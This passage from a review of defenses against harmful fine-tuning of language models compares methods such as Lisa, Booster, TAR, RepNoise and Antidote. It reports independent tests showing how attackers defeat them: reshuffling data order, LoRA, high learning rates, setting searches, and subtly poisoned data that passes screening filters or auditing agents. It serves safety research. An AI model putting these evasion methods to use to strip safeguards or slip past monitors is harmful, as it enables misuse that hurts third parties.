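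When 10% of the fine-tuning data was harmful, 40.2% of the model's answers were unsafe with Lisa, compared with 51.6% after ordinary fine-tuning. Much of the remaining harm came from a weak starting point, since a model trained only on alignment data gave unsafe answers 34.0% of the time. Measured from that baseline, Lisa prevented about two thirds of the damage. With no harmful data, it made almost no difference (34.9% against 34.6%). Lisa also reduces accuracy more on harder tasks, and on GSM8K it lowered Llama2-7B's accuracy from 22.1% to 17.9%.

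Running 1,000 steps took 8.3% longer with Lisa than with SFT. This somewhat understates the extra time, because only 900 of Lisa's steps use the customer's data. Lisa would take about 20% longer than SFT to run 1,000 steps on that data. These runs used LoRA, and Lisa's overhead grows with the number of weights being trained. When Liu and colleagues trained all the weights of Llama3-8B, Lisa took 0.42 hours, compared with 0.19 for SFT, and needed about 51 more gigabytes of memory.

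### What a filter leaves behind

A moderation model can filter out harmful examples before training, which seems simpler than these defenses, but it makes errors. When Huang and colleagues tested a moderation model released with the BeaverTails dataset, it missed 7.71% of harmful examples and wrongly flagged 3.64% of harmless ones.

Suppose a customer uploads 5,000 examples, of which 500 are harmful (p = 0.1). The filter lets through 500 × 0.0771, or about 39, of the harmful examples and discards 4,500 × 0.0364, or about 164, of the harmless ones. The harmful ratio falls from 10% to 0.9%. But 39 is still more than the ten examples that Qi and colleagues needed to compromise GPT-3.5 Turbo's safety, although they did not mix theirs with thousands of harmless ones.

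The filter looks worse for a more careful customer, with p = 0.01. It catches 46 harmful examples and misses about four, but it also removes about 180 harmless ones, which make up four-fifths of everything it removes. The customer may not mind losing 4% of the data, unless the filter keeps removing the same kind of example. A medical or legal business, for example, could lose the sensitive cases it most wanted the model to learn.

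A filter will let some harmful data through, so it makes sense to combine it with another defense. Over harmful ratios from 0.1 to 1, Huang and colleagues measured an average harmful score of 45.92 with no defense, 39.92 with Lisa, 39.08 with the filter and 34.18 with both. But they used the same moderation model to filter the data and to grade the answers. It probably misses the same kinds of harm in both, so these scores may overstate how well the filter works.

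The error rates were also measured on ordinary harmful examples, but an attacker can write examples to avoid detection. Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (2026) that training data can pass a screen and still make a model misaligned.

Developers have similar trouble with their own data. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, studied unwanted traits that Google's Gemini picked up in supervised fine-tuning, such as confusion about dates. For some small sets of prompts, dropping the prompts and their answers left the trait in place, while having a different model write the answers removed it. Many of the original model's answers apparently carried the trait, so removing the most suspicious ones was not enough.

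### Weighting examples and steering attention

*Adaptive Defense against Harmful Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Bayesian Data Scheduler (BDS), which gives each user example a weight and adjusts it during training, whereas a filter must accept or reject each example. The model trains on both alignment data and the weighted user data. Harmful examples conflict with the alignment data, so their loss tends to stay higher. BDS lowers the weight of any example whose loss is above the weighted average. If three equally weighted examples have losses of 1, 1 and 4, the average is 2, so the first two gain weight and the third loses weight.

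In the setting of the main Booster experiment, with p from 0 to 0.2, BDS had an average harmful score of 1.34, compared with 33.58 for SFT, 21.88 for Lisa and 10.94 for Booster. It also had the highest accuracy, 93.83. Unlike Booster, BDS doesn't need harmful examples to rehearse on.

The score stayed at 1.8 even when every user example was harmful. Weighting can't explain this, because the weights always add up to the same total and BDS can't lower them all at once. The 1,000 alignment examples in the mix presumably explain much of the result. The rule could also give low weight to harmless examples that are difficult, since they have a high loss too, although accuracy on the tested tasks did not drop.

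Surgery, from February 2026, acts on the model's attention heads, the components that determine how much each token draws on the others. Many heads direct a large share of attention to one token, usually the first, whatever it means. Liu and colleagues call the average attention on this "sink" token the head's sink value, and they subtract its value on refusals from its value on harmful answers. The result, d, is positive for about half the heads. Surgery minimizes

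u(w) + λ · (average over all heads of max(0, d)),

which pushes the positive values toward zero and leaves the negative ones alone.

On Llama3-8B with GSM8K, Surgery gave an average harmful score of 8.42, against 23.10 for SFT and 13.88 for Lisa, and took only 0.05 hours longer than SFT. It is less clear why Surgery works. More harmful data did produce more heads with a positive d, but the paper contradicts itself about the experiment meant to show cause. According to a heading, switching off these heads made the model less harmful, but the text below it says the opposite. Liu and colleagues did not compare Surgery with BDS, and the two methods' scores come from different models and tasks.

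### Repairing the finished model

All of these methods try to preserve safety during training that weakens it, and a higher learning rate (larger steps) or more epochs (passes through the data) weakens it further. Huang, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2024) found in *Antidote* that both alignment-stage and fine-tuning-stage defenses failed when either setting was raised. A provider cannot always keep both low, because some tasks need higher settings to reach good accuracy. A repair after training starts from the finished weights, so in principle its success should depend less on how training produced them.

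Resta, by Bhardwaj and colleagues, repairs the model by arithmetic on its weights. The provider subtracts the weights of an unsafe version of a model from those of a safe version, and adds the difference to the customer's model:

repaired weights = fine-tuned weights + γ · (safe weights − unsafe weights).

The constant γ sets the size of the correction. The method assumes that the difference between safe and unsafe is about the same whatever task the customer trained on.

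Safe LoRA uses a similar difference, such as the one between Llama2-7B and its safety-trained chat version, to define a set of safe directions. It then projects the fine-tuning update onto those directions, discarding the rest of the update. For example, if the safe and unsafe versions of a two-weight model differ by (1, 0) and fine-tuning changes the weights by (2, 3), Resta with γ = 1 would make the total change (3, 3), while a projection would leave (2, 0).

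The example also suggests how a projection could fail. If fine-tuning had changed the weights by (−2, 3), moving the first weight away from safety, the projection would leave (−2, 0), which is the harmful part. Real models have far more directions, so this may not happen often. But when Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested Safe LoRA on three chat models in *Panacea*, its average harmful score was 44.5, no better than SFT's 43.5.

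To choose which weights to set to zero, Antidote runs harmful examples through the fine-tuned model and scores each weight by its absolute value multiplied by the size of the input it receives. A weight of 0.5 with an input of size 4 scores 2, so it outranks a weight of 1.5 with an input of size 1. The provider then zeroes a chosen share of the weights, starting with the highest scores, which takes a few minutes.

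With 5,000 examples from SST2 and harmful data, and a learning rate ten times that of the Lisa experiments, Antidote lowered the average harmful score from 73.52 to 60.88 and accuracy from 95.00 to 93.05. Zeroing more weights makes the model safer but lowers accuracy further. At p = 0.2, raising the share of zeroed weights from 10% to 25% reduced the harmful score from 64.6 to 57.0 and accuracy from 93.4 to 80.1.

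The tests partly support the argument about training settings. On GSM8K, increasing training from 1 epoch to 40 raised Antidote's harmful score only from 61.5 to 63.6, while Lisa's rose from 55.4 to 75.0. But Antidote was less accurate than SFT after 40 epochs, at 13.9 against 24.6. Raising the learning rate from the lowest to the highest value tested still added about 15 points to Antidote's harmful score, compared with 27 for SFT.

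It is also doubtful that Antidote singles out the weights responsible for harmful answers. When Huang and colleagues computed the scores from harmless data instead, the average harmful score rose only from 67.35 to 68.48. The method may mostly zero weights that matter for every kind of answer, which would help explain the loss in mathematics.

Panacea grew out of a cruder repair. Wang and colleagues found that adding random noise to a fine-tuned model's weights made it safer but ruined its accuracy, so they looked for a more precise change. They took a step along the gradient of the harmful loss h, which gives the perturbation

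ε = r · ∇h(w)/‖∇h(w)‖,

where r is its size. Panacea trains the model to do well on the user's data and, at the same time, to make this perturbation as effective as possible:

max over w of λ[h(w + ε) − h(w)] − u(w).

When training ends, the provider adds Panacea's last perturbation, ε, to the model's weights. Panacea chooses ε to raise h, the model's loss on harmful data. Booster instead limits how much a simulated step can lower h.

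Wang and colleagues presented Panacea at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2025. On Llama2-7B with GSM8K and harmful ratios p from 0 to 0.2, its average harmful score was 19.1, compared with 40.3 for ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and its accuracy was slightly higher (16.2 compared with 15.8). Nearly all of the benefit came from the final step, the perturbation, which lowered the harmful score from 44.3 to 20.1 at p = 0.1. At the same ratio, Panacea also lowered the score from 84.8 to 41.7 when the attack and the defense used harmful data from different collections. The reduction was much smaller on AlpacaEval's general instructions, from 23.1 to 18.7.

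The survey classifies Panacea as a post-fine-tuning defense, but the provider has to compute the perturbation during fine-tuning, using its own harmful examples. Unlike Resta, Safe LoRA and Antidote, Panacea therefore cannot repair a model that has already been fine-tuned without this step. It is also sensitive to the setting λ. Making λ ten times larger lowered the harmful score to 5.3 but reduced accuracy from 16.7 to 8.7.

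## How well do the defenses hold up when others test them?

Almost every score quoted so far comes from the developers of the defense being tested or of a competing one. Independent tests are fewer, and their results are much less favorable.

### Why published scores cannot be ranked

The survey by Huang and colleagues lists the data, training method and starting model that each defense's developers used, and these differ widely. For example, TAR's developers started from a model that already had safety training and attacked it with data from the HH-RLHF collection, while Booster's developers aligned their own model and attacked it with data from BeaverTails. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) reviewed the developers' evaluations of TAR, Vaccine and two other defenses, and found no standard set of measures that would allow a conclusive comparison.

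Scores vary a lot even within one laboratory. The Georgia Tech group fine-tuned Llama2-7B on 1,000 examples, a tenth of them harmful, for three of its papers. With no defense, the harmful score was 55.2 in the Vaccine paper, 44.7 in the Lisa paper and 33.7 in the Booster paper. This range of over 21 points exceeds the benefit that either Vaccine or Lisa gave on its own in the group's main tests.

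Much of this probably comes from the starting model. The group usually aligns that model itself, because it needs its own alignment data to track the loss f. The resulting model can be weakly aligned, and with Vaccine or Lisa it often still gave unsafe answers about 40% of the time. Training settings also matter. Huang and colleagues say they chose a low learning rate for the survey's demonstration partly because it does not raise the harmful score much.

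Some comparisons reuse earlier measurements. The paper on the Bayesian Data Scheduler (BDS) gives average harmful scores for ordinary fine-tuning and for Booster that exactly match the averages of the figures in the Booster paper, so the BDS team apparently took them from there. This is reasonable if the setup is the same, but it doesn't count as a second test of Booster.

A defense's score is therefore useful mainly when compared with the undefended baseline from the same experiment. Even then, it is weak evidence of how well the defense would work on other models or against stronger attacks.

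### Repeating the tests of RepNoise and TAR

In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) repeated the developers' own tests of RepNoise, which pushes the model's representations of harmful text toward noise, and TAR, which simulates attacks during training. They used the defended models the developers had released and mostly kept to the kinds of attack the developers had said their methods would resist.

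RepNoise's developers reported that their model still refused over 90% of harmful test questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples. Their code always presented those examples in the same order. Qi and colleagues changed only the order, shuffling the examples differently in each of five runs. At two of the three learning rates, the worst run made the defended model about as harmful as the same model without RepNoise. The published results fell within the range of the five runs, so they weren't misreported, but an attacker who fails can try again with the examples in a different order.

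The TAR model was supposed to lack knowledge useful for making biological weapons. On WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of related knowledge, it scored about 25%, no better than guessing, while the original Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored about 70%. Qi and colleagues repeated three of the developers' attacks. The developers had reported that two of these failed completely and the third raised the score to about 45%. Over five runs with different random seeds, each attack raised the score above 60% at least once.

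Other ordinary changes weakened the defenses. When Qi and colleagues replaced the developers' training code with a widely used standard program, the attacks generally succeeded more consistently. A gentler learning-rate schedule also made attacks on TAR more reliable. The first steps of fine-tuning produced extremely large gradients, which may have damaged the model before it could relearn anything, so TAR may depend partly on the attacker training the model badly.

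The original TAR paper averaged its results over 28 attacks, which hid one of the defense's failures. Only two of the attacks used LoRA, and LoRA largely broke the defense. If 26 attacks leave a model's score at 25% and two raise it to 70%, the average is only about 28%. An attacker will use whatever works, so the worst result matters more than the average.

Qi and colleagues also found evidence that neither method had removed the harmful information. Fine-tuning the RepNoise model on just 100 harmless examples restored much of its tendency to answer harmful questions. Fine-tuning the TAR model on data its developers had meant it to retain largely restored its score on the biology test. Since neither dataset should have taught the models anything harmful, the information was probably still in them.

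### The developers' reply

Tamirisa and colleagues, who developed TAR, accepted two of the criticisms and traced both to mistakes. Qi and colleagues had found that the first released model scored above 45% on the biology test when asked the questions in Llama's usual chat format. Tamirisa and colleagues found that the data meant to preserve harmless abilities contained a significant amount of the material they wanted the model to forget. They cleaned the data and trained new models, which no longer had this weakness. Qi and colleagues confirmed the improvement but found that the new model had become overly sensitive to harmless biology questions.

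The other mistake involved random seeds. A software library had been replacing the developers' chosen seeds with a default, so their tests reused data orders already used to train TAR. After correcting this, Tamirisa and colleagues found that TAR's resistance was consistent for 500 steps of fine-tuning but varied at 1,000, the length of Qi and colleagues' attacks. In the revised paper, they claim resistance to "hundreds of steps", down from up to 5,000 in the earlier version. In the revised results, attacks raised the biology score to 35.2% on average, compared with 70.5% for the undefended model. TAR also lowered accuracy on other subjects from 67.3% to 54.7%.

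The reply leaves TAR with a real but much smaller benefit. Doubling the length of a training run takes an attacker little effort, so 500 steps is a low barrier. But this limit may be typical of the field. According to a review by Stephen Casper and colleagues, cited by Hossain and colleagues, developers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, while outside testers have found that the best defenses last only several hundred.

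RepNoise's developers had already acknowledged that high learning rates could break their defense. A later paper, *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026), gives a clear example of how much RepNoise's results depend on the random seed. It compares RepNoise with a rival method, BECON, under two attacks, one with 20 passes through the data and one with a higher learning rate. The table shows harmful scores.

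| Attack | Method | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 passes | RepNoise | 15.74 | 44.35 | 36.91 | 32.33 |
| 20 passes | BECON | 27.47 | 24.61 | 24.57 | 25.55 |
| Higher learning rate | RepNoise | 9.63 | 46.21 | 42.20 | 32.68 |
| Higher learning rate | BECON | 34.33 | 33.05 | 32.90 | 33.43 |

RepNoise would look much better in both attacks if it were tested with only the first seed, and worse with either of the other two alone. Many differences between defenses in this field are smaller than the gaps between RepNoise's runs, so a ranking based on one seed may mean very little.

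In their survey, Huang and colleagues accept that early defenses are sensitive to the learning rate, the prompt template and the number of passes through the data.

### TamperBench: many models under the same attacks

Hossain and colleagues built TamperBench to test models and defenses under the same conditions. They applied nine attacks to 21 open-weight models, including five with added defenses. For each combination of model and attack, a program tried 40 sets of attack settings. They kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, by no more than 10%. Without that limit, the search sometimes produced a model that complied with harmful requests but was too impaired to be much help. In one case, Qwen3-8B's score fell from 59% to 18%.

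The tests measured harm with StrongREJECT, which scores each answer from 0 to 1 according to whether it complies and how specific and convincing it is. All 21 models scored above 0.74 under at least one attack, and the undefended models with seven or eight billion weights reached 0.86 to 0.90. Size gave no protection in a smaller set of tests. After harmful fine-tuning with LoRA, Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the version with eight billion weights.

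Of the five defended models, TAR's did best, with a worst score 0.12 below the undefended model's. But before any attack it scored only about 0.18 on MMLU-Pro, compared with about 0.45 for the undefended model. Some of that loss came from not following the required answer format, and the rest from wrong answers.

Hossain and colleagues also applied seven alignment-stage defenses, with the original papers' default settings, to two versions of Llama-3-8B and to Qwen3-8B. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, four of the defenses, including Booster, left the average score under malicious attack within 0.04 of the undefended model's. TAR lowered that average from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had no effect on the other two models.

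T-Vaccine, the variant of Vaccine that disturbs only selected layers, did badly in a different way, by damaging the models' general ability. On the Llama models, T-Vaccine and another defense, CTRL, reduced MMLU-Pro scores from between 0.38 and 0.46 to between 0.07 and 0.09, which is no better than guessing on a test where most questions have ten options. T-Vaccine's developers had measured accuracy on the customer's task after fine-tuning, which can miss this damage because a model can learn to label the sentiment of a sentence while losing most of its general knowledge. The default settings may also suit Llama-3 poorly, since the developers chose them for other models.

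Because several of these defenses were designed for weaker attacks, Hossain and colleagues also tested a weaker attack, with at most 64 training steps and 2% harmful data. They tuned the settings of Booster and a version of TAR against it. Booster lowered the harm score from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on Llama-3-8B. The version of TAR lowered it from 0.39 to 0.22 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Under the full LoRA attack, the harm score was still at least 0.82 with every version of both defenses.

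So Booster can work if the provider tunes it well, at least on some models and against a mild attack. Tuning also affects the model's usefulness. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Booster's default settings lowered the MMLU-Pro score by 14 percentage points, and the tuned settings lowered it by 8.

### What rival developers report

Developers of newer defenses also test older ones, but they have an interest in the outcome. They usually choose the settings for all the defenses they compare, and they have more reason to tune their own carefully. Their criticisms can still be useful, especially when they identify a specific weakness.

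Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) argue in *Antibody* that alignment-stage defenses such as Vaccine and Booster are static, so they may not cope with long fine-tuning runs or high learning rates. In their comparison on GSM8K math problems with 20% harmful data, fine-tuning on more data made models more accurate but less safe. This agrees with the Georgia Tech group's results, in which both Vaccine and Booster weakened as the amount of user data grew.

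Antibody's alignment stage is close to Booster. It measures how far a small change in the weights could lower the harmful loss:

S(w) = h(w) − min over ‖v − w‖ ≤ ρ of h(v).

Here v stands for any set of weights within a distance ρ of w. A low S means that harmful fine-tuning has little to gain from its first steps. Each update follows ∇f + λ∇S, but λ changes during training:

λ = max(0, ξ − (∇S·∇f)/‖∇S‖²).

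The constant ξ sets how fast the method must lower S. Suppose ξ = 0.5 and ‖∇S‖² = 4. If ∇S·∇f = 3, ordinary safety training already lowers S fast enough, so λ is zero. If ∇S·∇f = 1, λ is 0.25. Nguyen and colleagues note that with a constant λ, the update would be the same as Booster's. Adjusting λ might help with Booster's sensitivity to its value, although the provider still has to choose ξ. Antibody then adds a fine-tuning stage that gives less weight to examples that look harmful, so its overall results can't show how much the change to Booster contributes.

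Tang, Peng and colleagues (2026) argue in *OASIS* that when defenses such as Vaccine disturb the model during safety training, the disturbances often conflict with the harmful gradients in a way that helps the model learn harmful features. Their method removes the part of the disturbance that lies along the harmful gradient. For example, if the disturbance is (3, 4) and the harmful gradient points along (1, 0), OASIS keeps only (0, 4). It also concentrates training on the layers that matter most for safety.

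Across four models and three tasks, Tang and colleagues report harmful scores about 60% lower than those of competing defenses. This reduction is relative, so its practical effect depends on the competing defense's score. It would lower a score of 10 to 4, but a score of 50 to 20, which would still mean one unsafe answer in five.

### Is it worth defending models that anyone can download?

The independent tests mostly concern open-weight models, where the attacker controls everything. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) reports that even attacks needing no fine-tuning raised success rates against TAR and SEAM from mostly below 10% to between 16% and 96%.

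Huang and colleagues doubt that a publisher is clearly responsible for what people do with a downloaded model, and they doubt that any defense could protect such a model. The evidence so far supports the second doubt.

Their doubt about responsibility is weaker. Tamirisa and colleagues argue that developers have a legal duty to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm, so a publisher could be liable if malicious users can easily adapt its model to cause critical harm. A simpler objection is that misuse can hurt people who had no part in publishing or modifying the model, and settling who was to blame doesn't undo the injury. Qi and colleagues similarly say that failing to stop malicious users of a very capable model amounts to failing to prevent the harm.

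A defense might also be worth having even if it eventually fails. Qi and colleagues compare the problem to rating safes. A safe rated TL-15 can withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes, and a defense that reliably held for 500 fine-tuning steps could be rated in a similar way. But someone who has downloaded a model can work on it in private for as long as they like, without a burglar's risk of being caught. Tamirisa and colleagues themselves say that attackers can eventually get around tamper resistance, and that a developer can't take back a model once it is public.

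Some of these results are too pessimistic for a company that hosts its customers' models. The customers choose the data but not the learning rate or the number of steps, so they can't try 40 sets of training settings as Hossain and colleagues did. The company can also screen out openly harmful uploads. The weakened attack in TamperBench, with 2% harmful data, is closer to this situation. But it stopped after 64 steps, while the usual run in the Booster paper took about 2,000, so it doesn't show that Booster would hold up in a typical job.

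A provider that hosts thousands of fine-tuning jobs will also encounter some unlucky data orders by chance. And because harmless data can undo RepNoise, ordinary customers can remove that defense without meaning to.

Qi and colleagues and Hossain and colleagues tested defenses that act before the user's fine-tuning, because only those can protect a downloaded model. Neither group tested Lisa, BDS, Antidote or Panacea, which need a provider that controls the fine-tuning run or the finished model. The evidence for these four methods still comes mainly from their developers and the developers of rival defenses.

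### Auditing the model before release

A hosting provider can also inspect a fine-tuned model before letting the customer use it. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, used an AI agent for this. The agent could examine the training data and question the model from before and after fine-tuning, and it gave each fine-tuning job a risk score. They tested it on eight kinds of attack that basic screening of the data missed, and on five harmless fine-tuned models. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless jobs, the best version of the agent detected 56.2% of the attacks.

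That is a useful result against attacks designed to escape notice, but a provider would still need to review the flagged jobs before refusing anyone. Suppose 50 of 10,000 fine-tuning jobs are malicious. The agent would catch about 28 of them and miss 22. It would also flag about 100 harmless jobs, so nearly four out of five flagged customers would be innocent. The agent also had difficulty with harmless data that weakened a model's safety only slightly, which is the damage an ordinary customer is most likely to cause.
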